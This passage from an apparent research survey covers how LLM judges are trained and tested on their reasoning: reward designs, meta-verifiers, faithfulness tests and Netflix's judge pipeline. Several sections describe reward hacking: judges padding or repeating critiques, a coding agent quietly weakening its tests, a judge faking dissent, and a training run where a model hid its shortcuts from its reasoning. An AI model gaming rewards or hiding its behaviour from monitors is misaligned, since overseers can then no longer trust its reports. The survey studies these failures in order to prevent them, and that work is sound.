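Suppose an expert gave four reasons and the judge matches three of them. If the matches are at ranks 1, 3 and 4, average precision is (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/4) / 4, or 0.60. If they are at ranks 3, 4 and 5, it is (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5) / 4, or 0.36. Rationale consistency is 0.75 in both cases, so only average precision rewards the judge for listing the expert's reasons earlier.

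The next table compares the product with an equal-weight sum for four traces in one group. The advantages are those that GRPO would compute.

| Trace | Product | Advantage | Sum | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches at ranks 1, 3, 4; right verdict | 0.60 | +1.42 | 0.80 | +1.23 |
| Matches at ranks 3, 4, 5; right verdict | 0.36 | +0.46 | 0.68 | +0.57 |
| No matches; right verdict | 0 | −0.94 | 0.50 | −0.38 |
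| Matches at ranks 1, 3, 4; wrong verdict | 0 | −0.94 | 0.30 | −1.42 |

If the reward is the product of the reasoning and verdict scores, a trace with the right verdict but no matching reasons gets as low a reward as one with the wrong verdict. Adding the scores instead gives that trace a much higher reward, and training would reinforce it if every other trace in the group had the wrong verdict and reasons that matched no better.

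Multiplying the reasoning and verdict rewards has two weaknesses. If no trace in a group matches any human reason, every reward is 0 and the item provides no training signal, even when some verdicts are right and others wrong. Multiplication also works only if neither reward can be negative. *JudgeLRM* (Chen et al.) subtracts 1.5 points for picking the wrong winner, and multiplying that penalty by a reasoning reward of 0 would cancel it.

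Average precision also never falls when a judge adds reasons to the end of its list, so training on it creates a weak incentive to pad the list. Wang and colleagues fixed the list's length for evaluation but not for training. Suppose the first judge in the table stops after four reasons. If it added 16 more and the last one matched the expert's fourth reason, its average precision would rise from 0.60 to 0.65. F1, which penalizes unmatched reasons, would fall from 0.75 to 0.33.

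### What the hybrid reward achieved

Wang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on HelpSteer3 comparisons, once with the hybrid reward and once with the verdict reward alone, and kept everything else the same.

| | Verdict only | Hybrid reward |
|---|---|---|
| **14B model** | | |
| RM-Bench | 83.6 | 86.7 |
| JudgeBench | 70.0 | 79.1 |
| Average | 76.8 | 82.9 |
| **30B model** | | |
| RM-Bench | 84.9 | 87.1 |
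| JudgeBench | 75.7 | 82.0 |
| Average | 80.3 | 84.6 |

Both benchmarks score only verdicts, so supervising the reasons improved the verdicts as well. The gain was larger on JudgeBench, which has harder knowledge and reasoning questions, but it was uneven. The 30B model did no better on mathematics in either benchmark, or on safety. Its largest gain was on JudgeBench's code questions, where it rose from 76.2% to 95.2%. Those percentages fit a set of 42 pairs, so the gain may be only eight more correct verdicts.

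The researchers then used each of the two 30B judges to train another model and tested it on Arena Hard v2, a benchmark of open-ended requests. The model's creative-writing score was 41.1 before training, 62.0 after training with the verdict-only judge, and 69.1 after training with the hybrid judge. On difficult general requests, the scores were 12.6, 19.1 and 21.2, but the confidence intervals of the last two overlap. Wang and colleagues suggest that creative requests often contain constraints, such as a word limit or a required element, that a verdict-only judge may not check. However, an LLM judge grades this benchmark, and the Meta and Yale study showed that models can learn to mislead such graders.

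The judge's reasons also improved, though mostly on the kind of data it had trained on.

| Rationale consistency | HelpSteer3 (in domain) | Creative writing (out of domain) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.2505 | 0.2385 |
| Verdict only | 0.2108 | 0.1677 |
| Hybrid reward | 0.3718 | 0.2526 |

The hybrid reward raised consistency by almost half in domain and by about 6% out of domain. Most of its out-of-domain lead over verdict-only training arose because verdict-only training lowered consistency there. The judge may have learned mostly which faults HelpSteer3's annotators tend to write down, but the general habit of looking for specific faults does seem to have carried over. On HelpSteer3, the share of reasons citing specific evidence rose to 98.7%, and one-sided praise almost disappeared.

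Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding the reasons alone, but the judge then gave verdicts that contradicted its reasons. This can happen because a human list often includes faults in the winning response. In the advertisement example, the expert noted that the winning set left out playing "in advance". A judge can therefore find every reason on the list without learning how the expert weighed them. Without a verdict reward, nothing in training connects the judge's reasons to its verdict.

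### Paying a bonus for good reasons

A milder design keeps the verdict reward and adds a bonus. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang and colleagues call their version RM-NLHF:

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{invalid format} \\ 0 & \text{wrong verdict} \\ 1 + \lambda R_{\text{process}} & \text{right verdict} \end{cases}$$

$R_{\text{process}}$ is 1 if the core arguments in the judge's critique match the human's with an F1 above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. With this bonus, unlike with the product, a correct verdict with a worthless critique still receives a reward of 1. But a correct verdict always receives more than a wrong one, and when every trace in a group has the correct verdict, the bonus can still separate good critiques from bad ones. The comparison covers only the final critique and leaves the longer reasoning before it unsupervised.

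The researchers made the bonus conditional on a correct verdict because they had found that critiques behind wrong verdicts almost never resembled the human's. They tested both this condition and the bonus itself on a 7-billion-parameter judge. The paper reports an average of 0.6481 over seven benchmarks for the full method, but the seven scores in its table average 0.6344. The averages for the other versions are correct.

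| Version of the reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.634 |
| Bonus for wrong verdicts too | 0.628 |
| No bonus | 0.616 |

With the corrected average, the bonus added 1.9 points instead of 3.2, and withholding it from wrong verdicts added 0.6 points instead of 2.0. The bonus still looks useful, but the case for restricting it to correct verdicts is weaker than the paper suggests. The training curves give that restriction some further support, because when wrong verdicts also received the bonus, the similarity of the judge's critiques to human ones stagnated or fell late in training.

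During training, the judge learned to exploit the similarity measure. An early version scored only recall, the share of human points covered, so the judge learned to produce far too many critiques. Its reward rose while its benchmark results fell. Switching to F1 removed that incentive, but after long training the judge began repeating the same critique, and its verdicts got worse. The researchers then instructed the model that measures similarity to check for repetition first. Average precision is also vulnerable to excess critiques, though less so, as the padded list example shows.

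Most preference data has no human critiques. Giving the bonus only where critiques exist worked worse than giving no bonus at all, perhaps because this trained the judge to two different standards. The researchers instead trained another model on the items with critiques to predict the reward, and used its predictions for the rest. They had to keep training this model alongside the judge, because a frozen copy became less accurate as the judge's critiques changed.

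### All or nothing

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule that gives a judge 1 if its verdict is right and a meta-judge accepts its reasons, and 0 otherwise. The results for a 14-billion-parameter judge on HelpSteer3 show that verdict accuracy may reveal little.

| | Verdict accuracy | Right verdicts with reasons that fail the check |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.1% | 40.0% |
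| Verdict only | 75.5% | 46.9% |
| Verdict and reasons | 76.3% | 29.2% |

The judges then provided the rewards for training another model, whose average score on eight benchmarks started at 53.9. The score rose to 59.1 with the untrained judge, 59.4 with the verdict-only judge and 61.7 with the judge trained on both signals. With 8-billion-parameter judges, the verdict-only judge led to a slightly lower score than the untrained one (57.6 against 58.1), while the judge trained on both led to 59.7. Across the judges tested, the share of comparisons with both a correct verdict and accepted reasons correlated with these results at 0.92 or more on all three judge benchmarks, while the correlation for verdict accuracy was no more than 0.38.

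Several of the eight benchmarks test mathematics or code, where a model gains little by misleading a grader, so this is better evidence than a single score from an LLM judge. It is weaker evidence about human reasoning, because Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons. For HelpSteer3 it summarised what human annotators had said, but for the other data it had only the preference label and came up with the reasons itself. Lai and colleagues point out that rejecting reasons unlike the reference could penalise a valid alternative, but reply that strong models rarely fail the check. However, those models may resemble Gemini more than they resemble people, and Gemini 3 Pro, which was also the meta-judge for these figures, failed least often.

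### An independent rerun

Li and colleagues tested both the hybrid reward and RM-NLHF against their own method, EnGRICH, which also pays its bonus only for right verdicts.

| Average accuracy on seven benchmarks | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.91 | 63.10 |
| Verdict only | 65.93 | 67.44 |
| Hybrid reward | 65.86 | 66.60 |
| RM-NLHF | 66.25 | 67.21 |
| EnGRICH | 69.22 | 70.32 |

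Neither of the older methods clearly beat training on verdicts alone. When the Gemma judges supplied rewards for another model, both methods again did about as well as verdict-only training, and EnGRICH did better than all three.

This result for the hybrid reward doesn't contradict the original experiment, in which both judges had the same data. The hybrid reward needs human reasons, so Li and colleagues could use it to train a judge on only 12,000 comparisons, while the verdict-only judge had 60,000. Together, the two results suggest that a judge learns more from a comparison with reasons than from one without, but that about five times as many comparisons with only verdicts can make up the difference.

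RM-NLHF's weak result is harder to attribute to a lack of data, because it used all 60,000 comparisons. The judges may be part of the explanation, since they were smaller than the 14B and 30B models in the hybrid experiment, and the Qwen judge didn't reason at length before answering. Researchers may also tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, so a rerun by a group with no method in the comparison would be useful.

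### Checking reasons against the text

All these methods compare the judge's reasons with someone else's, so a real fault that the reference omits earns nothing. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, avoid this by checking the judge's reasons against the text itself. Their judge, which they call a verifier, reads a mathematical proof, lists its flaws and gives it 0, 0.5 or 1. Experts had scored the training proofs on the same scale. At first the reward was

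$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times \left(1 - |s' - s|\right)$$

with $s'$ the judge's score and $s$ the expert's. A judge could therefore earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing the flaw. To prevent this, experts rated a set of the judge's analyses, and the researchers trained a meta-verifier on those ratings. It checks whether the flaws are real and whether they justify the score. Its rating, also between 0 and 1, became a third factor in the product. The average rating of the judge's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before.

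The same meta-verifier was used to train the judge and to measure this improvement, so some of the improvement could come from analyses that score well with the meta-verifier without being better. New ratings by the experts would show how much of the improvement is real.

Checking against the text has the opposite weakness to rationale consistency. The judge loses its reward if it invents a flaw, and it can get credit for a real flaw that the expert overlooked. But a judge that finds one fatal error and misses two others can still get full marks, because the one error justifies a score of 0. Hybrid training would penalize the judge for missing the other two if the expert had listed them. A developer could use both checks for an essay, though a meta-verifier can establish that a sentence contains no evidence far more easily than that an argument is unpersuasive.

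The same project uses a weighted sum to train the model that writes the proofs, which is a solver rather than a judge but must also assess its own work. Its reward is 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times the quality of the self-assessment. A wrong proof with an accurate account of its flaws receives up to 0.24, while the same proof presented as correct receives nothing. Rewarding one part without the other makes sense here because the developers want the model to admit failure.

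### Merging scores when the judge is in use

A developer can also combine the two kinds of evaluation without training the judge. *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Process Evaluators* (2025) has a model judge each step of a mathematical solution separately, then judge the solution as a whole. The steps belong to the text under evaluation, not to the judge's own reasoning. The final score is

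$$s_{\text{final}} = \alpha\, s_{\text{outcome}} + (1-\alpha)\, s_{\text{process}}$$

with $\alpha$ = 0.5. Much depends on how the step scores become one number. Suppose four steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, and the whole solution scores 0.8. If the lowest step counts, the final score is 0.50. If the developer averages the steps' log-odds, $\log\frac{s}{1-s}$, and converts back, the steps together score 0.79 and so does the solution.

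Averaging the judge's step scores worked better in the experiments than taking the lowest one, even though a single wrong step usually ruins a proof. The step scores are unreliable, and in a long solution the lowest one is quite likely to be a mistake by the judge.

The judge can't exploit the formula because it isn't being trained, but a model trained on the merged score could. With equal weights, a solution whose steps all look sound gets at least 0.5, even if the judge assigns zero probability to the answer being correct.

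### The case against mixing

Some critics argue that combining process and outcome signals is dangerous, even though each is acceptable alone. Suppose a coding agent earns approval for each step and a further reward if the finished program passes its tests. If training credits early steps for that later reward, the agent can learn to make an early, harmless-looking change that weakens the tests later. A supervisor might approve every step and still miss the plan. This is multi-step reward hacking, which process supervision was supposed to prevent. The proposed remedy is to reinforce each step only for the approval it receives at the time, regardless of later results.

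Every reinforcement-learning method in this section breaks that rule, because GRPO and similar algorithms credit early tokens for a reward that arrives at the end. But the danger is much smaller for a judge that writes one short evaluation than for the coding agent. The judge can't change the essay or the teacher's grade, which are fixed before it starts. The meta-judge also reads all the reasons together, so a plan spread over several sentences is almost as easy to spot as a trick in one.

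The tricks researchers have reported fit this view. Padded lists, repeated critiques and verdicts that contradict the reasons can all be seen in a single evaluation. Approving each sentence separately would not have stopped the repetition and could have made it worse, because each copy of a sound critique looks fine on its own.

The argument is stronger when the evaluation itself has stages. In JudgePanel, the verdict reward for a wrong verdict is 0.3 if any speaker initially chose the right answer and 0 otherwise. When a speaker changes position, the discussion reward is 1 if the verdict is right and 0.3 if it is wrong. If the judge can only guess which of two replies is better, its expected score on each reward is 0.5 when all its speakers agree from the start and 0.65 when one dissents and then gives in. Training could therefore teach the judge to fake a disagreement early to increase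 its later rewards.

Qian and colleagues report that 91.0% of changes of position on RewardBench, and 85.7% on RM-Bench, led towards the right answer. They take this as a sign of real deliberation. But a dissenter who always gave in to the majority would produce similar figures, since the judge's overall accuracy was 91.3% on RewardBench and 87.5% on RM-Bench. A better test would remove the dissenter's first statement and check whether the verdict changes.

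The risk should also grow for judges that search the web, run code or evaluate a text over many rounds, because their early steps affect what evidence they see later. A judge that can predict which response it will be rewarded for preferring could learn to search only for faults in the other.

Keeping the signals apart also has a drawback. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a judge only for its reasons, it stopped basing its verdicts on them. This did not fully test pure process supervision, because nobody supervised the step from the reasons to the verdict. A fairer test would include a checker that also approves or rejects that step without seeing the human's verdict. Even then, the judge could weigh sound reasons differently from the teacher, and only the teacher's grades, or an explanation of how the teacher weighs reasons, could correct that.

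## Whether the written reasoning produces the verdict

Copying, selecting, correcting and rewarding a judge's reasons all assume that the reasons determine the verdict. If they don't, a developer can improve what the judge writes without changing how it decides. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a judge only for its reasons, its verdicts contradicted those reasons, which made the problem easy to see. The problem is harder to notice when the reasons fit the verdict but played no part in producing it.

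A judge's reasoning is faithful if the considerations it states led to the verdict, and an after-the-fact justification if the verdict had other causes and the reasoning was written to fit it. Suppose a judge compares two essays about the high street, picks the first because it is 400 words longer, and writes that the first is more accurate about parking. The first essay may be more accurate, and a teacher grading the essays may have given the same reason. But if the longer essay had been less accurate, the judge would still have picked it and given a different reason.

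A judge can give a bad reason faithfully, for example by writing "The first essay is longer, so it is better" when length did decide its verdict.

### Each step as a smaller outcome

One objection to process supervision is that it only supervises outcomes on a smaller scale. A judge's written step, such as "Nothing supports the claim about trade," is the result of calculations that nobody has inspected, so a teacher who approves it is approving an output, as with a grade. The judge may have checked the essay for evidence and found none, or it may have learned that short essays usually get this complaint. The developer hopes that the written steps describe what happens inside the judge, but the training doesn't guarantee that they do.

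The objection is correct about what the teacher can observe, but smaller outcomes are much easier to check. The teacher can check the sentence about trade by rereading a paragraph or two, whereas checking a grade of 2 means grading the essay again. There is also less room for unwritten reasoning between two written steps, because a language model can carry out only a limited number of successive operations before each token. A longer chain of reasoning has to pass through the text, so in a long mathematical proof the model probably does much of its reasoning in the written steps.

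This reply is weaker for judges, because detecting that an essay is long or sounds confident takes very little computation. A judge can reach a verdict from such a cue before it writes anything. The Qwen model that rated philosophical critiques gave useful ratings as a single digit with no written reasoning, so when a judge does write reasons, they may not affect its verdict.

Checking each step also doesn't control which steps the judge includes. A judge that already favors the longer essay can list four real faults in the shorter one, and every sentence will pass the teacher's check. Comparing the list with the teacher's own reasons would reveal some of what the judge left out, such as the teacher's complaints about the longer essay.

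### Testing the connection

Researchers can test whether the written reasoning affects the verdict by changing the reasoning, changing the text being evaluated, or asking for the verdict at a different point.

| Test on the high-street essay | Informative result | How the test can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Replace "Nothing supports the claim about trade" with "A survey supports the claim about trade", and let the judge finish | The grade rises, so the sentence affects the grade | If the grade stays the same, the judge may have reread the essay and ignored a false sentence |
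| Pad the essay without adding content | The grade rises while the reasons praise the argument, so length is an unstated influence | The stated reasons may still have had some influence |
| Ask for a grade immediately, and again after the reasoning | The grade changes, so the reasoning had an effect | If the grade stays the same, the reasoning may have confirmed a sound first impression |

A developer can also add real evidence to the essay and check whether the judge's reasons change. If the judge still lists missing evidence as a flaw, that criticism is probably not based on what the essay contains.

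None of these tests can prove that a trace is completely faithful. Editing a sentence in the trace can show that the sentence affects the grade, but not that the trace mentions everything else that affects it.

### Labels that change verdicts but rarely appear in the reasons

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, attached invented labels to texts without changing the texts. Six judges compared 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of stories. For example, the researchers labelled the first story as written in 2025 and the second as written in 1950, then swapped the dates in another version of the prompt. They measured how much more often the judge picked a story when it had the favoured label, and how often the judge mentioned the label in its reason.

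| Comparing stories | Shift towards "2025" (points) | Reasons that mention the date | Shift towards "educated" author (points) | Reasons that mention education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

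A shift of 71 points means swapping the labels changed at least 71 of the 100 verdicts. The true number could be higher, because the shift is the difference between two selection rates, and changes in opposite directions cancel out.

The judges mentioned the labels more often when they compared factual answers. The date appeared in 46% of Gemma's reasons and 57% of Qwen's, while their verdicts shifted by 37 and 32 points respectively. Using the date is more defensible here, since a scientific explanation from 1950 may be outdated. GPT-4o's verdicts shifted by 30 points on the same questions, but the date never appeared in its reasons.

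Mentioning a label also doesn't show that the label affected the verdict. When labels gave the author's ethnicity, Gemma's reasons mentioned the label in 25% of factual comparisons and Qwen's in 46%, but their verdicts shifted by only 0 and 3 points. A developer who searched the reasons for signs of bias would have flagged these two judges for ethnic bias, though they showed almost none, and missed Claude's strong preference for recent stories.

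The experiment is weaker evidence about reasoning traces than it seems, because its prompt asked for the choice first and the reason second. The researchers call these reasons chains of thought, but a reason written after the choice can't have produced it. The results show that judges' explanations leave out real influences, but a trace written before the verdict might leave out fewer. The labels may also have decided only close comparisons, in which case the qualities the judges cited could still have affected their verdicts.

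All six judges are now old, but newer ones are still easy to sway. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports twelve tests of bias, in which the median of five judges from 2026 changed 9.7 verdicts per 100 beyond chance. The figure was 8.7 for GPT-4o and 14.0 for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. These tests measured only verdicts, so they don't show whether newer judges' written reasoning more often mentions what swayed them.

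### Writing down the evidence first

One remedy is to make the judge collect its evidence before stating a preference. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested this on five judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each document, one model wrote two summaries with the same content in different words, so a good judge had no reason to prefer either. The researchers then padded one summary or gave it a more confident tone.

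The judges used three procedures. In the simplest, they chose a summary and briefly explained the choice. In the second, they assessed accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. In the third, called Proof-Before-Preference, they wrote notes on the same four criteria with supporting quotations, then scored the summaries from those notes, which they could no longer change.

| Range across the five judges | Choose and explain | Four criteria | Fixed notes |
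|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts moved towards the padded summary (points) | 4–11 | 9–14 | 0–2 |
| Explanations that echo the padding | 30–55% | 48–70% | 15–26% |
| Verdicts moved towards the confident summary (points) | 4–11 | 8–14 | 0–2 |
| Explanations that echo the confident tone | 48–67% | 50–70% | 18–26% |

An explanation reflects the padding if, for example, the judge praises the extra words as "detail". Such a judge is similar to the one that decides by length and then cites accuracy.

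Asking the judges to work through four criteria made them easier to sway. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that an assertive tone raises scores on criteria such as fluency. But the result may not apply to reasoning written before a verdict. They say the judges write notes on each criterion first, but the prompt they print asks for the verdict and then two to four sentences of explanation.

Fixed notes did much better. They also made the judges' verdicts less sensitive to authorship labels in another test, where the researchers gave false labels for who or what had written each summary and then corrected them. Judges with fixed notes changed their verdicts 5% to 22% of the time after the correction, compared with 76% to 85% with either of the other procedures.

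Part of this stability comes from judges declaring more ties. When the summaries had no labels, judges with fixed notes called 82% to 94% of the pairs equal, while judges that chose and then explained almost never did. A tie is the right answer for two summaries with the same content, but a judge that is reluctant to choose would also look stable here. Testing the judges on summaries that differ in quality would show whether they recognize equal content or just avoid choosing. The experiment also has no confidence intervals, and the scoring prompt still includes the original texts, so only an instruction stops the judge from using them again.

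Tapwal and colleagues measure stability instead of faithfulness, which they consider too hard to verify directly. If $X$ is the texts, $C$ an irrelevant cue and $r$ the verdict, a judge is stable when

$$\Pr(r \mid X, C) = \Pr(r \mid X)$$

and when its explanations don't change with the cue either. They call this a necessary condition for reliable explanations. It isn't necessary for faithful ones, though. A judge that prefers recent stories and openly says so fails the test, even though its explanation is faithful. A judge that decides by some cue nobody thought to test can pass.

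### Verdicts with and without reasoning

Comparing verdicts given with and without written reasoning provides some evidence that the reasoning affects the verdict. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested judges both with a detailed explanation written before each verdict and with no explanation. Without the explanation, their verdicts generally became less consistent on easy comparisons. On hard ones, weaker models often did much worse (Qwen3-30B deteriorated by 52%), while a few of the strongest models, including DeepSeek-V3, stayed stable or improved slightly.

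So the written reasoning helps at least some judges, but the comparison doesn't show why. The content of the reasons may help, but writing a few hundred tokens also gives a model more computation before it answers. A researcher could separate the two effects by replacing the reasons with unrelated text of the same length. If the verdicts stayed just as consistent, the benefit would not come from the content of the reasons.

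Editing the reasoning is a more direct test. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports such a test on models answering ordinary requests, not on judges. The researchers inserted a hint into a model's reasoning that led the model to leave an expected item out of a list. They then asked the model why the item was missing, and used an LLM judge to classify each explanation as disclosing the hint, inventing another reason or avoiding the question. The hints influenced the answers, but the models tended not to disclose them.

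A reasoning trace can therefore affect an answer even when a later explanation of that answer is false. For a developer who wants to supervise how a judge decides, the trace before the verdict is probably a better target than an explanation requested afterwards.

### Why a meta-judge can't see the difference

Training methods that reward reasons usually rely on a meta-judge, which reads only the text. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) suggests that reading the text can reveal little about an explanation's fidelity to the decision. Three LLM judges each rated 2,800 explanations of why a request had been denied, and gave 84% to 89% of them a 4 or 5 out of 5 for correct reasons. These ratings barely distinguished high-fidelity explanations from the rest, with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.56, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

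The researchers got much better results with a more specific question, which was whether changing exactly the facts named in the explanation would get the request allowed. With this question, one of the judges, Luna, separated valid explanations from the rest with an AUROC of 0.97. A meta-judge for essays could get a similar question, such as whether adding evidence about trade would raise the grade. The researchers could check the answers about denied requests exactly, but there is no such check for a teacher's grade. The developer would have to add the evidence, rerun the judge and check the new grade.

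### What happens under direct pressure

Training that puts pressure on a model's written reasoning can make that reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that applied such pressure directly. The run was not part of any production model, and the model was producing solutions to tasks, not judging. Google looked at the model's reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task properly.

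Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often hacking-related terms appeared, fell by 61% during training. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, and solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden, mentions stayed roughly constant, so pressure on the reasoning probably reduced them in the first run.

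If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, there would have been 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent ones would have risen from about 11 to 46, while open ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A developer who watched only the vocabulary would have seen a large improvement while the model's behaviour got worse. Still, nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts were visible in the reasoning at the end.

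Penalising what a judge writes could easily backfire in the same way. Suppose a developer wants a judge to stop scoring essays higher for being long, and penalises every trace in which the judge criticises an essay for being short. The judge can avoid the penalty by leaving length out of its traces while still scoring long essays higher.

Rewarding a judge for matching the teacher's reasons is safer in one respect, because the judge can't earn the reward by leaving things out. To match "Nothing supports the claim about trade" reliably, it has to detect that the essay makes a claim about trade and doesn't support it. But the judge can earn the reward even if this finding doesn't influence its verdict, and it isn't rewarded for disclosing an influence that the teacher didn't mention.

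The teacher's own omissions can make this worse. If length sometimes sways the teacher but the teacher never writes that down, the judge learns from the grades to prefer long essays and from the reasons to explain that preference in other terms. Training on both then directly rewards after-the-fact justification.

It is hard to tell from the reasons alone whether this has happened. After Wang and colleagues trained a judge on both signals, nearly all its reasons cited specific evidence. Learning to check the text would produce reasons like these, but so would learning to justify its choices better. The judge's verdicts on other benchmarks also improved, which suggests that the training changed more than the writing.

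### Using reasons that are only partly faithful

Supervised reasons can help people check a verdict even if those reasons didn't produce it. A teacher can compare "Nothing supports the claim about trade" with the essay. The grade is defensible if the judge's reasons are true and serious enough to justify a 2, and the teacher knows to look again if they are false. Process supervision speeds up this check when it makes the reasons more specific and accurate. But it doesn't protect against a judge that consistently leaves out one side's faults, so the teacher still has to read some essays without the judge's help.

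Incomplete reasoning can also reveal problems. In *CoT Monitoring*, GPT-4o checked one of OpenAI's reasoning models for reward hacking in coding tasks during training, and it did much better when it could read the model's reasoning than when it saw only the actions and outputs. That model was solving problems, not judging, but a judge's trace could be useful in the same way. If a judge complains about length in its trace, that is worth investigating, though length may still have affected the verdict if the trace never mentions it.

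A developer can also make the verdict depend more on the written reasons by having one model write notes on the essay and a second model grade from the notes without seeing the essay. Unlike the fixed notes in Tapwal and colleagues' experiment, these notes would be the grader's only source of information about the essay, and a person could read them. The notes could still be biased, for example by listing more faults for short essays, and the grader would miss anything they omitted. But a teacher could correct a note and be sure that the grader would receive the correction.

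Researchers can also describe a judge's behaviour without relying on its stated reasons. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) presents a method that summarises a judge's decisions about harmful content as a set of rules and checks them against individual cases. The rules matched the judge's decisions closely, but people struggled to follow them and understood the judge only marginally better.

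Whichever method a developer uses to supervise reasons, it is worth holding out a set of padded and relabelled texts and running the judge on them before and after training. If the reasons improve but padding sways the verdicts as much as before, the judge has probably learned only to write better reasons.

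## Costs and daily practice

Held-out tests and training data come out of the same budget, most of which usually pays for people's time. The table compares the four signals for the high-street essay. It assumes that a teacher needs 5 minutes to read and grade an essay, 2 more to write a few reasons, 5 more to correct a judge's trace, and 30 more to write out a full trace.

| Signal | Teacher's time per essay | Computation | Expertise needed | Main failure |
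|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied steps | 7 minutes with brief reasons, 35 with a full trace | One ordinary training run, on longer texts | Grading, and explaining the grade | The judge learns the phrases without the checks behind them |
| Selected steps | 5 minutes | Often 16 or more traces per essay before training starts | Grading | Bad reasoning that reaches the right grade gets through, and hard essays drop out |
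| Improved steps | 10 minutes | One trace per essay | Grading, and finding faults in fluent reasoning | The teacher accepts a plausible draft |
| Verdict alone | 5 minutes | Lowest with fine-tuning, much higher with reinforcement learning | Grading | The judge learns a shortcut, such as length |

### What $10,000 buys

Suppose a teacher costs $60 an hour, a sampled trace costs 1 cent, and the developer has $10,000. These prices are assumptions too. The developer should set aside money for the test first, because its size depends on the precision needed. If the judge matches the teacher on 80% of $n$ test essays, the margin of error at 95% confidence is

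$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{n}}$$

which is 10 points for 60 essays and 5 points for 250. Suppose one teacher grades 250 test essays and two others also grade 100 of them, so that the developer can see how often teachers agree with one another. Those 450 gradings cost $2,250 and leave $7,750 for training data.

| Training data | Cost per essay | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| Grades alone | $5.00 | 1,550 |
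| Grades, with 16 sampled traces to select from | $5.16 | 1,501 |
| Grades with brief reasons | $7.00 | 1,107 |
| Edited critiques | $10.00 | 775 |
| Full traces written by the teacher | $35.00 | 221 |

Brief reasons seem worth collecting here because the teacher has to read the essay anyway. In Li and colleagues' rerun, 12,000 comparisons with reasons trained a judge about as well as 60,000 with verdicts alone. If that ratio held for essays, 1,107 grades with reasons would train a judge about as well as 5,500 grades alone. It may not hold for a dataset this small, and judges that only imitated human reasons did worse overall than judges trained on labels. But a developer who has collected reasons can still train on the grades alone.

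Giving reasons adds proportionally much more time when the texts are very short. If a verdict takes 15 seconds and a reason takes another minute, each explained verdict takes as long as five bare ones. If an explained verdict is also as useful as five bare ones, collecting reasons would only break even.

### The Netflix system

Netflix reduces this work by requiring written reasons only when a rater rejects a message. Each message is one sentence that recommends a title by comparing it with something the member has already watched. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company built, used and monitored judges for these messages during several months of experiments. The system produced hundreds of thousands of messages a week. Checking 300,000 a week by hand, at one minute each, would take 125 people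 working full time.

Netflix's writing experts first wrote labelling guidelines, which also served as the judges' first rubrics. The company then collected about 900 messages with human pass or fail labels. The experts wrote some deliberately bad examples, a language model wrote some borderline cases, and the rest came from the system itself. About 54% were failures, far more than in normal output, because the judges needed enough failures to learn from.

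Three judges each check one essential criterion, which Netflix keeps confidential. To tune a rubric, the company repeats these steps:

1. The judge labels the messages under the current rubric and gives a reason for each label.
2. For messages that both the judge and the human rater failed, a meta-judge checks whether they gave the same reason.
3. Another model sees the wrong labels, along with the correct failures that had the wrong reason, and rewrites the rubric.
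4. The rubric with the best score on separate validation messages wins.

The score is

$$s = 3\,\mathrm{Spec} + \mathrm{Rec} + \mathrm{RA}$$

where Spec is the share of bad messages that the judge fails, Rec is the share of good messages that it passes, and RA is the share of bad messages that it fails for the human's reason. Suppose one rubric catches 90 of 100 bad messages, 72 of them for the right reason, and another catches 95, but only 60 for the right reason. If both pass 80% of good messages, they score 4.22 and 4.25, so the second rubric wins narrowly. Netflix puts the most weight on catching bad messages because a wrongly rejected message can be rewritten, while a bad one reaches members.

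Kong and colleagues compared this method with an otherwise identical one that used only the labels, splitting the data in eight ways. Reasons helped most on one criterion. There, the label-only method failed to improve on the original rubric, while the method with reasons caught more bad messages and passed slightly more good ones. On another criterion, reasons helped the judge catch more bad messages but made it reject more good ones. The third rubric already had little room for improvement, and the two methods did equally well. The paper gives only the changes in these rates, so we don't know how often the final judges agree with people.

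The meta-judge matched human raters on 98.6% of 300 pairs of reasons. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing in how many pairs the two reasons agreed. If they agreed in nearly all of them, a meta-judge that always answered "agree" would score almost as well. The meta-judge also comes from the same model family as the judges, so it may share their errors.

Kong and colleagues conclude that a modest set of labels with reasons is more useful than a large set of labels without them. Their experiment shows that adding reasons to the labels for the same 900 messages helps, but it didn't test a larger set of labels without reasons.

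### Blocking, revising and monitoring

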